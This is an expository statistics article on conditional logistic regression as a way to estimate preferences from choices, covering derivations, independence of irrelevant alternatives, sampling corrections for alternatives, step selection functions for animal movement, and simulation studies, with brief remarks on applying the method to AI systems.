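# Conditional Logistic Regression as a Way to Estimate Preferences, from Animal Movement to AI Systems

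## How a choice among alternatives becomes a likelihood

Conditional logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating, from a record of choices, how much each attribute of the options mattered to the choice. On each recorded occasion, an agent chose one option from several, and the analyst has measured attributes of them all. These might be the fare and travel time of every way to get to work, or the tree cover at every spot an elk could have reached in the next hour. Economists call the method conditional logit and use it to study purchases and house moves. Ecologists use it to study tracked animals, and epidemiologists to study patients. The calculation is the same whatever makes the choices, so the method may also be useful for studying AI systems.

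Inferring a preference depends mainly on comparing the chosen option with the options not chosen. Suppose an animal spends half its time in woodland and half in open fields. If half the land is woodland, the animal appears indifferent. If only a fifth of the land is woodland, the animal uses each hectare of woodland four times as heavily as each hectare of field, so it is unlikely to be indifferent.

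### The formula

Call everything the agent could have done on one occasion its choice set. An option with attribute value x gets the score exp(βx), where β is the selection coefficient, the weight of that attribute in the agent's choices. The probability that the agent takes option i is its score divided by the sum of the scores over the choice set:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

With several attributes, βx becomes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, and nothing else changes.

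Suppose three options have attribute values 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 1. The scores are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37, so the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At β = 0 each option would get a third. At β = 2 the split would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An analyst observes the choices and has to estimate β from them. Suppose the agent meets this same set ten times and takes the first option five times, the second three times and the third twice. The likelihood of any candidate β is the probability of that whole record, which is the product of the ten choice probabilities. At β = 1 it is roughly 0.51⁵ × 0.31³ × 0.19². The estimate is the β that makes this product largest. At that β, the average attribute value the model predicts equals the average among the options the agent took. Here the chosen options average 0.65 and β = 1 predicts 0.66, so the estimate is slightly lower,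 at 0.93. Its standard error is about 0.8, so ten choices are not enough to distinguish this agent from an indifferent one.

The likelihood is easy to maximize because its logarithm is strictly concave, as McFadden (1976) notes in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of such models. It therefore has a single peak, and a computer can't stop at a merely local one. The curvature of the log-likelihood at a given β depends only on the available options, not on which one the agent chose. If the options in a set hardly differ in x, choices from that set carry very little information about β.

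Anything that is constant within a choice set, such as the weather that day, the agent's age or its hunger, has no effect on the likelihood. It adds the same constant c to every option's βx, so exp(c) multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. This is convenient because the analyst needn't measure any of these variables, but it also means their effects can't be estimated, as *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a chapter by Breslow and Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, points out. The analyst can partly get around this by multiplying a constant variable by one that varies within the set, such as hunger times food density. The product differs between options, so it can have a coefficient.

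The manual for *cmclogit*, a command in the widely used statistics program Stata, has an example with 885 fictitious car buyers who choose between American, Japanese, European and Korean cars. The number of local dealerships varies between the four nationalities, so it gets one ordinary coefficient. A buyer's income is the same whichever car the buyer considers, so it can enter only as a separate effect for each nationality relative to a base, here American cars. In the fitted model, richer buyers lean towards European cars. The choice sets also differ, because 43% of the buyers have no Korean dealership nearby, and for them the sum runs over three options.

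### Where the noise comes from

The usual justification for the exponentials is a random utility model. Each option has a utility Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ = βxᵢ is the part the analyst can account for and εᵢ is everything else, and the agent chooses the option with the highest utility. If the ε terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula above. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, and the probability of a value below ε is exp(−exp(−ε)).

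If option i has total utility Uᵢ = u, a rival j has lower utility with probability exp(−exp(Vⱼ − u)). The product of these probabilities over all rivals, multiplied by the probability density of Uᵢ at u, is exp(Vᵢ − u) · exp(−S·exp(−u)), where S is the sum of exp(V) over all options, including i. Integrating over u gives the probability of choosing i, which is exp(Vᵢ)/S.

The Gumbel distribution has some theoretical justification, since it describes the maximum of a large number of random quantities, but convenience is also a good part of the reason for using it. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a book-length tutorial by Betancourt (2026), also says that most related distributions give no closed formula for the choice probabilities.

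Psychologists and economists have interpreted the noise differently. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work behind that year's economics prize, contrasts psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who treated choice itself as probabilistic, with McFadden, who assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness reflects information the analyst lacks. Both interpretations can lead to the same equation, so choice data alone can't show which is right about a given agent.

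### The red bus and the blue bus

Divide one option's probability by another's and the sum underneath disappears:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(β(xᵢ − xⱼ))

The right-hand side involves only the two options being compared, so the odds between them do not depend on what else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the worked example, the odds of choosing the first option over the second are 1.65 to 1, with or without the third.

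IIA can give implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus, and the bus company adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. Under IIA the odds between car and blue bus must stay at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model gives each of the three options a third of the commuters. The share of drivers drops from a half to a third, but one would expect the drivers to go on driving and the bus riders to divide evenly, with a quarter of all commuters on each bus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960 against Luce's version of the model. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without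 it.

In random utility terms, the plain logit fails here because it assumes that the noise is independent across options. Whatever the analyst hasn't measured about the blue bus (the smell, the driver's habits) is equally true of the red one. One remedy, nested logit, groups similar options and estimates how alike they are. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden applies this to similar dwellings in one community, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the model is the plain logit. As the index approaches 1, two equally good options in a group count as one against everything outside it, so adding a second bus draws almost no one out of their cars.

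IIA isn't always wrong, though. Betancourt notes that if the second bus shortens the wait, some drivers might well switch. When IIA holds, removing options doesn't change the odds between those that remain, so an analyst can estimate β from the chosen option and a sample of the rest. But checking IIA requires choices from sets that vary, because different patterns of substitution can fit choices from one fixed set equally well.

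### Scale, and why ratios survive it

So far the noise has had a fixed width. If the width varies, the score becomes exp(sβx), where the scale s measures how consistently the agent chooses. A larger s means less noise. As s grows without limit, the agent always takes the option with the highest βx, and as s falls to zero, it picks at random.

The parameters s and β appear only as a product, so they cannot be estimated separately, however many choices are observed. An agent with β = 2 and s = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and s = 2, although the first cares twice as much and the second is half as noisy. Software sets s to 1, so each reported coefficient is an estimate of sβ.

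The sign of each coefficient and the ratio between any two stay the same when the scale s changes. If a commuter's coefficients are −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per dollar of fare, doubling s makes them −0.20 and −1.00, and in both cases one dollar weighs as much as five minutes. The ratio gives the amount of one attribute that would make up for a loss of another. Scale also matters when comparing two agents. If all of one agent's coefficients are twice the other's, the two may have identical tastes and differ only in consistency. Betancourt handles this by fixing one agent's scale as the reference and estimating the others relative to it.

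### Commuters, patients and elk

McFadden counts at least three independent streams of work that led to the multinomial logit: statisticians working on bioassay, economists following up an analysis of travel decisions, and McFadden's own work, which grew out of Luce's choice theory and a research problem about how highway routes are selected. McFadden had a program running the estimates by 1965. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), which gave the method its name among economists, began as a Berkeley working paper and was published in 1974. Logit models already existed by then, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits McFadden with the new step of deriving one from an economic theory of how a population chooses.

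Epidemiologists arrived at the same expression for a problem in which nobody makes a choice. In a matched case-control study, researchers match each patient who has a disease (the case) with one or more people of similar age and background who don't (the controls), then compare their past exposures. Given the exposures found in a matched set, the probability that the case is the one who fell ill, rather than one of the controls, is the case's exponential score divided by the sum of the exponential scores of everyone in the set.

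IARC's chapter applies this to 63 matched pairs from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer. In 29 pairs only the case had taken oestrogens, and in 3 pairs only the control had. Pairs in which both or neither had taken them don't affect the estimate, because the exposure is constant within each pair and cancels. The estimated odds ratio is therefore 29/3, or 9.67, and the coefficient is its logarithm, 2.27. The chapter also shows that an ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for every pair gives the wrong answer. The number of intercepts grows with the number of pairs, and the estimated odds ratio is the square of the correct one, which here would be about 93 instead of 9.67. Conditioning therefore matters a great deal when sets are small, as choice sets in the data often are.

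*An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* (Florko, Togunov and colleagues, 2025) describes the resource selection function, with which ecologists compare the places an animal used with random points from its whole home range. This method treats the entire range as available at every moment, which is implausible when a collar reports every hour, since an elk can't cross its range in an hour. The step selection function, a more complex tool, limits the comparison to places near the animal's last location. It models the next location as the product of habitat selection and a movement kernel, which is the distribution of next locations if habitat had no influence.

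To fit a step selection function, the analyst usually draws a handful of control locations for each step and groups them with the location the animal actually went to as one set of alternatives. The probability that the animal chose the observed location from this set is then exactly the conditional logit formula. Step length and turning angle are included as attributes alongside the habitat. Snow depth at the animal's current position is the same for every candidate next step, so it would cancel out on its own. It is instead multiplied by step length, which lets the model represent shorter steps in deep snow. *Using step selection functions to analyse human mobility using telemetry data* later applied the method to people's movements in a study of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease.

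### What "preference" means here

An implicit preference here means the set of weights that best describes an agent's choices, whether or not the agent could state them and whatever internal process produces them. When we say that an elk prefers woodland, we are describing where it goes, given where it could have gone. The coefficient for woodland doesn't show what woodland is like for the elk, or whether anything in its brain represents trees as good.

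The same formula produced a coefficient of 2.27 for oestrogen in the cancer study, where nobody chose anything. A good fit therefore can't show that there is a chooser, let alone one that wants anything. McFadden made much the same point in 1976, remarking that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit model without any theory of choice behind it.

The description can still be wrong. If the woods lie along the rivers and the analyst has left out water, the woodland coefficient will partly reflect the animal's attraction to water. The description can also be right in only one setting. Betancourt warns that utilities may change with the number of options in a choice set or the order in which an agent meets the sets, and that what people choose in a survey (stated preferences) may not match what they buy (revealed preferences). It is reasonable to call a coefficient a preference to the extent that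 it stays stable when the options change.

A learned agent is a system whose behavior comes from training, such as a language model acting on tasks. When a language model picks from a written list of options, its input includes the whole list, so how it evaluates any one option can depend on all the others. Often the developer also wrote the list, whereas an elk doesn't choose from a list that someone gave it. The formula will return coefficients for a language model as readily as for a commuter, but those coefficients may not describe the model's choices when someone else writes the list.

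## Why a sample of alternatives is enough, and when it is not

The denominator of the choice formula sums over every option the agent had. A commuter may have three, but a family looking for a home could choose any dwelling in the city, and an elk could be at any of infinitely many points an hour from now. In transport models with tens of thousands of destinations, the computer has to recompute the sum for every traveler for each new value of β. Analysts usually keep the chosen option, draw a few others at random, and fit the regression as if that short list were the whole choice set.

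A short list of sampled alternatives can give the right estimate of β even though the probabilities within the list are far from those in the full choice. For example, a dwelling with one chance in a million of being chosen among all the dwellings in a city may have an even chance in a list of two. Bayes' rule is enough to show why the estimate can still be right.

### Guessing which option the agent chose

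Suppose the agent's choice comes from a distribution p, and the analyst draws K alternatives independently from a sampling distribution q. The analyst shuffles the K + 1 options and shows them to a colleague, who must identify the one the agent chose.

If option k was the choice, then p produced option k and q produced all the others. The probability of that is p(xₖ) times the product of q(xⱼ) over the other members of the list. Every position was equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the colleague divides this expression by the sum of the same expression over all the members. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all K + 1 values of q leaves

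P(k was the choice) = [p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)]

An option is likely to be the choice if the agent takes it more often than the analyst samples it. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) uses the same expression for models that predict a word from its context, where the options are all the words in the vocabulary.

Now let p be the conditional logit, exp(βx)/Z, where Z is the sum over the full choice set. Z is the same for every member of the list, so it cancels, and it was the only part that required the full set. What remains is

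P(k was the choice) = exp(βxₖ − ln q(xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ − ln q(xⱼ))

This is again a conditional logit, but with K + 1 options instead of a million and a known term, −ln q, added to each score. In statistical software, this sampling correction is entered as an offset, which is an attribute whose coefficient is fixed at 1.

If the analyst leaves out the correction, the regression still produces coefficients, but it estimates ln(p/q), which is selection relative to the sampling distribution. If q is uniform over the choice set, ln q is the same for every option, so leaving out the correction does not change the coefficients. If the analyst draws alternatives in the same proportions as the agent chooses them, p/q is 1 everywhere and every uncorrected coefficient is zero, however strong the agent's preferences are.

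Sometimes the relative quantity is the useful one. Mikolov and colleagues' word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors, does not correct its scores for sampling. Ma and Collins show that, with a closely related training objective and words sampled at their ordinary frequencies, the score for a pair of words estimates how much more often the second word appears near the first than it does in general. This holds up to a constant and requires an extra assumption about normalization. The relative score is convenient for studying meaning, because otherwise common words such as "the" would score highly with almost every word, but it gives a biased estimate of what an agent prefers.

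### McFadden's sampling theorem

Independent draws are only one way to build the list. The general result comes from the 1978 paper on residential location in which McFadden also treated similar dwellings. Call the list D, and let π(D|j) be the probability that the analyst's procedure would have produced exactly this list if the agent had chosen j. The same use of Bayes' rule gives

P(i | D) = exp(βxᵢ + ln π(D|i)) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + ln π(D|j))

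where the sum covers only the members of D. The theorem is that if the agent's choices follow a logit, maximizing the likelihood built from this expression gives consistent estimates, meaning that they converge on the true β as the number of observed choices grows.

Sampling must meet a requirement that McFadden calls positive conditioning. If a sampled set D can arise when the agent chose i, it must also be able to arise when the agent chose any other member of D. Otherwise, an analyst could rule out some members as the agent's choice just from how the set was drawn. With independent draws, every option the agent might choose must therefore have some chance of being sampled.

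A stronger property, uniform conditioning, holds when π(D|j), the probability of drawing the short list D given that the agent chose j, is the same for every j in D. The correction is then a constant and cancels, so the analyst can run the ordinary regression on the short list. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example with ten alternatives. The analyst keeps the chosen one and draws two of the other nine at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so π(D|j) is 1/36 whichever alternative in D the agent chose.

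Uniform conditioning fails in one of McFadden's examples, where the analyst divides the choice set into classes, such as communities, and draws one dwelling from every class except the one the buyer chose from. The correction is then ln 1,000 for a dwelling from a community of 1,000 dwellings and ln 10 for one from a community of ten, because the first dwelling represents a hundred times as many alternatives.

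The correction is easy to derive when each unchosen alternative j enters the list independently with its own probability qⱼ. Then π(D|j) is the product of the q's of every member except j, times a factor for the alternatives left out. Only qⱼ is missing from the product over all members, so π(D|j) is a constant divided by qⱼ, and its logarithm is −ln qⱼ plus a constant. Daly, Hess and Dekker (2014), in *Practical solutions for sampling alternatives in large-scale models*, chose this scheme largely because the correction is simple. If the analyst draws with replacement instead, the same option may come up twice. The analyst can then keep both copies in the sum, or merge them and add the logarithm of the count to the correction.

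Guevara warns that people often repeat the theorem without its qualification, as if any subset of the alternatives would do. In general, the analyst needs the correction and can drop it only under uniform conditioning. McFadden pointed out a partial exception when the sampling rates differ only between classes and the model has a separate constant for each class, because those constants absorb the correction. The constants are then wrong as measures of preference, but the other coefficients are fine.

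### A forest sampled three ways

The animal in the earlier example ends half of its steps in forest, although only 20% of the land it can reach in the next hour is forest and the rest is open field. It uses each hectare of forest four times as heavily as each hectare of field, so the true coefficient for forest is ln 4 = 1.39.

An analyst records 1,000 steps, 500 in forest and 500 in field, and draws one alternative for each. Only pairs with one forest and one field location affect the estimate. As with the matched cancer patients, the uncorrected coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between the two kinds of mixed pair. If 20% of the sampled alternatives are forest, like the land, then on average the animal is in forest and the alternative in field in 500 × 0.8 = 400 pairs, and the animal is in field and the alternative in forest in 500 × 0.2 = 100. The coefficient is ln(400/100) = 1.39,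 which is correct.

Now suppose the analyst oversamples forest, so that it makes up 50% of the sampled locations but only 20% of the reachable ones. The offset for each location is ln(reachable share/sampled share) for its habitat, which is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for forest and ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for field. The corrected forest coefficient is the uncorrected one minus the difference between the two offsets. The uncorrected coefficient here is 0, so the corrected one is 0 − (−0.92 − 0.47) = 1.39.

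| Forest among sampled alternatives | Pairs with only the choice in forest | Pairs with only the alternative in forest | Uncorrected coefficient | Offset for forest | Offset for field | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 100 | +1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 0 | −0.92 | +0.47 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 100 | 400 | −1.39 | −1.39 | +1.39 | 1.39 |

The animal behaves identically in all three rows, but without the offset it would seem to prefer forest in the first, be indifferent in the second and avoid forest in the third. Drawing more alternatives doesn't correct this. With a hundred per step, 80% of them in forest, the uncorrected coefficient would still be −1.39, but with a smaller standard error. If the draws within each habitat are uniform, only the forest coefficient is distorted, so an estimate for steepness, for example, would be unaffected.

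To calculate the offset, the analyst has to know how the alternatives were drawn and what the agent could have done. The sampling method is usually on record, but the analyst has to assume what the animal could have done, and no offset can correct a wrong assumption. In a simulation by Guevara, the choosers considered only ten of 100 alternatives, and a model fitted to all 100 overestimated the ratio of two coefficients by 32%. For a learned agent, the sampling probabilities may also be unknown, since a developer who gets alternatives from a language model may not know how likely that model was to write each one.

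Guevara mainly studies sampling from the chooser's own past choices, which are increasingly easy to collect from transit cards and shop scanners. This sampling distribution leans as far as possible towards what the chooser likes. Since q equals p, the exact correction would cancel β from the likelihood altogether. Guevara leaves the correction out and lists each past choice once, however often the person made it. With five past choices per person, the simulated estimates kept roughly the right ratio to one another, but a coefficient whose true value was 0.5 came out at 0.185. Guevara attributes the shrinkage to noise from the small lists. Judging by the ratio p/q, a more direct reason is that people only weakly prefer today's choice to other things they have chosen.

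### The step selection likelihood

Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, write the probability density that a step selection function gives to location s as

p(s) = w(s)φ(s) / ∫ w(z)φ(z) dz

Here w(s) is habitat selection, usually exp(β × habitat at s), φ is the movement kernel given the animal's current and previous locations, and the integral runs over the study area. The model is a conditional logit with a continuum of options. The integral compares the step the animal took with every other step, weighted by how good each destination is and how easily the animal could get there. It has no formula because w depends on the habitat map, which doesn't follow a simple mathematical function.

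The analyst therefore replaces the integral with an average over sampled points. The formulas below sum over K sampled points z and the observed location s, and omit constant factors that don't affect the estimates.

| Source of the sampled points | Contribution of one step to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The movement kernel φ, estimated beforehand (simple Monte Carlo) | w(s) / Σ w(z) |
| A uniform distribution over the area (uniform Monte Carlo) | w(s)φ(s) / Σ w(z)φ(z) |
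| Any distribution q that the analyst picks (importance sampling) | w(s)φ(s) / Σ [w(z)φ(z)/q(z)] |

The other two forms are special cases of the third. If q is uniform, it is a constant and drops out. If q is the kernel, it cancels with the kernel in the sum, and the φ(s) left in the numerator is a known number that doesn't affect the estimate of β. Dividing the numerator by q(s), which is also known, turns the third form into the p/q formula.

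The first form is the easiest to fit, and it was the usual one for years after Fortin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 to study elk and wolves. But the analyst estimates the kernel from the observed steps, which already reflect habitat. If good feeding patches lie close together, the animal will take short steps because of the food, and the analyst will mistake them for a tendency to move short distances. Michelot and colleagues note that this biases the estimates, and that the standard errors of the habitat coefficients omit the uncertainty about the kernel.

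With importance sampling, the analyst can estimate the movement kernel and habitat preferences together. Suppose the analyst draws step lengths from an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 meters and includes step length as an attribute. The length coefficient is then relative to the sampling distribution, just as the uncorrected forest coefficient was. If the true kernel is also exponential, the length coefficient estimates 1/500 minus 1/(true mean). A coefficient of 0.0005 per meter then implies 1/(true mean) = 0.0015, so the animal would average 667 meters per step if habitat had no influence. Avgar and colleagues' integrated step selection analysis, now widely used, makes this kind of adjustment after fitting.

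Analysts who draw distances uniformly can easily mistake the result for a uniform sample of the land. A ring between 900 and 1,000 meters from the animal has 19 times the area of a disc of radius 100 meters around it, but this method puts the same number of points in each, so the ring gets a nineteenth as many points per hectare. The method is legitimate as long as the analyst treats it as importance sampling and applies the matching correction.

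Points are most useful where w × φ is large. Animals rarely take very long steps, so most points scattered over a whole study area add almost nothing to the sum. Analysts therefore normally limit uniform sampling to a disc that covers any plausible step. They can also use a regular grid, which Michelot and colleagues call uniform quadrature. It has no random variation, but its error shrinks only as the grid gets finer.

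The analyst can choose the sampling distribution separately from the kernel in the model. Michelot and colleagues drew one set of points for a red deer in northern Germany and used it to fit four kernels. The best-fitting kernel combined a Weibull distribution for step length with a wrapped Cauchy distribution for turning angle. Standard conditional logistic regression cannot fit this kernel because it requires both w and φ to have an exponential form. Michelot and colleagues still consider the standard software safe when both functions have that form.

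### One formula, two readings

Ecologists tend to describe the sampled likelihood as an approximation. Hooten, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Movement Models with Mechanistic Selection Functions*, say that the regression approximates the underlying spatial model as the number of sampled points goes to infinity. Michelot and colleagues explain that smaller samples introduce error because the fitting uses the logarithm of an average over random points. The average is an unbiased estimate of the integral, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of the integral's logarithm. Michelot and colleagues advise increasing the number of random points until the estimates stop changing, and cite a review that found published studies using from 2 to 200 points per step.

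Ma and Collins, on the other hand, prove that for any fixed number K of sampled alternatives per choice, even K = 1, the estimates converge on the truth as observations accumulate. The ecologists' reading implies that K = 1 should not work.

Both readings are correct because they are about different probabilities. At K = 1, the expression is a very poor estimate of how likely the observed step was among all possible steps, but it is exactly the probability that the agent chose this option and the analyst drew the other one. The same β governs both probabilities, so the analyst can learn it from the exact one. The analyst needs the full sum only to predict how often the agent will take a given option.

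The exact reading holds only if the sum includes the chosen option. Michelot and colleagues include it, and describe this as a slight departure from textbook Monte Carlo that reduces bias when K is small. The Bayes derivation gives a stronger reason to include it. If the analyst in the forest example sampled at 20% forest with K = 1 and divided by the score of the sampled alternative alone, the logarithm of each step's contribution would be β times the difference between the chosen and the sampled location, which averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The total would then increase without limit as β increases, so there would be no estimate. *Sampling of alternatives in random regret minimization models* (Guevara, Chorus and Ben-Akiva, 2016) makes the same point more generally, noting that the supposed probability can exceed one without the chosen option.

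A regular grid doesn't fit the exact reading either. If the analyst adds the observed location to a fixed grid, that location will normally be the only point off the grid, so anyone could identify the animal's choice without knowing its preferences. Positive conditioning therefore fails, and the grid can be justified only as an approximation to the integral, which is good if the grid is fine enough.

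A small K makes the estimates less precise. The loss is easiest to calculate when q equals p. Every member of the list is then equally likely to be the choice, and the information in the list is the variance of x within it. On average that is K/(K + 1) of the information in the full choice set, so one alternative per choice gives half of it, four give 80% and twenty give 95%. When q differs from p, a looser bound applies. Ma and Collins prove that, once K is large enough, the gap in mean squared error between the sampled and the full likelihood is at most a constant divided by √K.

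In the forest example, 1,000 steps with one alternative each give a standard error of 0.11 when the alternatives are 20% or 80% forest. At 50% forest it is 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the full choice set. So the 50% design, which makes the preference undetectable in the uncorrected regression, gives the most precise estimate once the offset is included. Daly and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying how well a sample approximates the sum over the full choice set. They show that for a given expected number of independently drawn alternatives, the approximation has the smallest variance when the sampling probabilities are proportional to exp(βx). The analyst doesn't know β beforehand and has to use a rough guess from earlier studies.

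Consistency only guarantees that the estimates approach the true values as the number of choices grows. A thousand steps with a few badly placed points each may contain so little information that the estimates are still biased. In Michelot and colleagues' simulations, both the bias and the scatter fell as K grew, so raising K until the estimates settle is good advice on either reading, provided the correction is applied. Rules that tie K to the size of the choice set are harder to defend. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (Dekker, Bansal and Huo, 2025) cites a suggestion to sample at least an eighth of the alternatives and preferably a fourth. A city with a million dwellings would then require at least 125,000 per buyer, although under the K/(K + 1) rule a few dozen well-chosen ones should lose very little precision.

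Daly and colleagues also recommend that analysts who sample alternatives use "sandwich" standard errors, which stay valid when the model is somewhat wrong. Under the exact reading, the ordinary standard errors already include the uncertainty added by sampling if the logit is true, so sandwich errors mainly protect against the logit being false.

### When the odds depend on the rest of the set

All of this assumes that choices follow a logit and so satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any choice model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that i was chosen, given the list, as π(D|i) times the probability of i in the full choice set, divided by the sum of the same products over the list. Under IIA, the unknown sum over the full choice set cancels, leaving scores that depend only on each option's own attributes. If IIA fails, the odds between two options on the list can depend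 on options outside it.

Sampling alternatives gives the same odds as offering people a shorter menu only under IIA. Of the commuters with two buses, half drive and a quarter take each bus. Suppose the analyst lists each commuter's choice with one alternative drawn at random from the other two. In the lists that contain the car and the red bus, the car is the choice two times in three, which matches the two-to-one odds in the full set. But if the red bus were the only alternative to driving, half of the commuters would take it, and the odds would be even.

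In practice the logit is often only roughly true. Daly and colleagues point out that the sampled regression may then fail to reproduce the coefficients from the full choice set, but that the full regression would be misspecified too. Repeating the analysis with a different sampling distribution is a sensible check, because the estimates should agree apart from noise if the logit holds and the corrections are right.

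McFadden's theorem does not extend to nested logit or the larger family it belongs to, multivariate extreme value (MEV) models. In these models, an option's score includes a sum over similar options, and sampling leaves some of those options out. *Sampling of Alternatives in Multivariate Extreme Value (MEV) Models*, by Guevara and Ben-Akiva, scales up the sampled members of the sum to make up for the missing ones, so that an option with one chance in ten of being sampled counts as ten. It also applies the usual correction for sampling.

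Random regret models break IIA in a different way. An agent who minimizes regret compares each option with every other option on every attribute, and regret rises when another option is better. With one attribute, the regret from choosing i is the sum over the other options j of ln(1 + exp(β(xⱼ − xᵢ))). The noise is independent across options, as in the plain logit, but IIA fails because each option's regret depends on the whole choice set. Guevara and colleagues estimate regret from a sample of the other options and prove that the estimates are consistent if the number of sampled alternatives grows with the number of observations. For the usual standard errors to be valid, the number of alternatives must grow faster than the square root of the number of observations. If 30 alternatives are enough at 1,000 observations, an analyst would need more than 42 at 2,000. In the plain logit, K can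 stay at 1 however many observations there are.

The most widely used model without IIA is mixed logit, in which each agent follows a plain logit with its own weights β. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) cites McFadden and Train's result that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

Sampling causes trouble here because the list is evidence about the agent. Suppose half the animals end 90% of their steps in forest and the other half end 10% there, the land is half forest, and the analyst draws one alternative uniformly for each step. A list with two forest locations is nine times as likely to come from a forest-lover as from another animal. The correct likelihood therefore gives each type of agent a weight W, the probability of the list for that type divided by its average probability.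 For this list, W is 1.8 for the forest-lovers and 0.2 for the rest. If the forest-lovers also dislike steep slopes more, the choice between these two locations mostly reflects that group's weight for slope, and an analyst who counts both types equally will misinterpret the choice.

Calculating W exactly requires the full choice set, which defeats the purpose of sampling. In *Sampling of alternatives in Logit Mixture models*, Guevara and Ben-Akiva (2013) developed a consistent and asymptotically normal estimator. They showed that in practice it can reduce to what they call the naïve approach, which sets W to 1 and uses the ordinary logit correction. Dekker and colleagues report that the remaining bias was very small in later simulations by Keane and Wasi with sampled sets of modest size.

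Dekker and colleagues argue that Bayesian estimation doesn't need W. Their procedure draws a value of β for each agent during estimation. Given that value, the agent's choices follow a plain logit model, for which McFadden's correction is sufficient. I expect less from this approach than they do.

Averaging over the drawn values of β exactly reproduces the likelihood with W set to 1, so any bias the naïve approach has with small lists should remain. The bias shrinks when each agent makes many choices, because the data then determine that agent's weights almost regardless of the assumed population distribution. The analyst can then also fit a plain logit to each agent separately, and the original theorem applies to each fit.

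A flexible model also makes predictions less precise. According to *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, if the analyst assumes nothing about substitution beyond rational choice, the observed choices generally give only upper and lower bounds on the choice probabilities for a choice set that nobody has yet observed.

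## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

McFadden proved that the estimates approach the true coefficients as the number of choices grows, but an ecologist may have only a thousand steps from one animal. To find out how accurate the estimates are with that much data, researchers program a simulated animal or commuter with coefficients they set themselves, record its choices, and estimate the coefficients from that record as if they didn't know them.

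In *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning*, Fronville, Pichler and colleagues (2026) ran one of the simplest tests of this kind. Their simulated animals responded to a single habitat attribute, with true coefficients from −2 to 2. The estimates from conditional logistic regression had no significant bias, and close to 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When the true coefficient was zero, the regression gave a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, as it should.

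Another simulation used nine attributes. Of the 36 possible interactions (products of two attributes), only three had an effect. A neural network, which can learn interactions without the analyst specifying them, had a mean squared error of 0.08 over all the coefficients, compared with 0.14 for the regression. The network's whole advantage comes from the 33 coefficients, out of 45, that belong to interactions that don't exist. The regression had a lower error on the nine main effects (0.02 against 0.03) and on the three real interactions (0.15 against 0.27). But it typically gives a nonexistent interaction a coefficient of around 0.4 or −0.4, so it is unwise to include every possible interaction.

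### Where to put the sampled points

Michelot and colleagues simulated one track of 1,000 locations to isolate the error from sampling alternatives. The simulated animal had a selection coefficient of 5, and its steps would have averaged 0.5 distance units if habitat had no influence. They then placed K points around the animal at each step and estimated the coefficient, repeating this for values of K from 5 to 200.

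They compared three ways to choose the points: uniformly at random on a disc whose radius was the longest observed step, on a regular grid over the same disc, and by importance sampling from distributions fitted to the observed step lengths and turning angles. For the two random methods, they redrew the points 50 times at each K, always on the same track. The grid involves no randomness, so they ran it once.

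They measured bias relative to the estimate with 5,000 points per step rather than the true value of 5. Maximum likelihood is biased in finite samples, so an estimate from 1,000 steps would differ from 5 even with an exact integral. Measuring from 5 would have mixed that bias with the error from approximating the integral, which they wanted to isolate. Their simulation therefore shows how quickly the estimate approaches the 5,000-point estimate as points are added, but not how close the 5,000-point estimate is to the true value.

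Bias and spread fell as K grew. Importance sampling gave less scattered estimates than uniform sampling. The grid usually overestimated the coefficient, and both random methods seemed to do better. Michelot and colleagues show the size of these errors only in a plot, whose scale runs to 1.5, so the worst estimates were probably too high by a quarter or more of the true coefficient. Uniform sampling and the grid still gave somewhat biased estimates even at fairly large K. They conclude that placing the points well is often better than adding more.

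With the simulated movement kernel, uniform points are inefficient because most of them fall at distances that few steps reach. Ignoring habitat, the longest of 1,000 steps would be about 2.3 units. Three quarters of the area of a disc of that radius is more than 1.15 units from the center, so three quarters of the uniform points would fall there, but only about 6% of the steps would be that long.

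### Estimating movement and habitat selection together

Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, proposed a way to avoid the bias that comes from estimating the movement kernel beforehand. The method needs only ordinary conditional logit software. The analyst fits a gamma distribution to the observed step lengths, draws alternative steps from it, and then uses the regression's output to correct the distribution.

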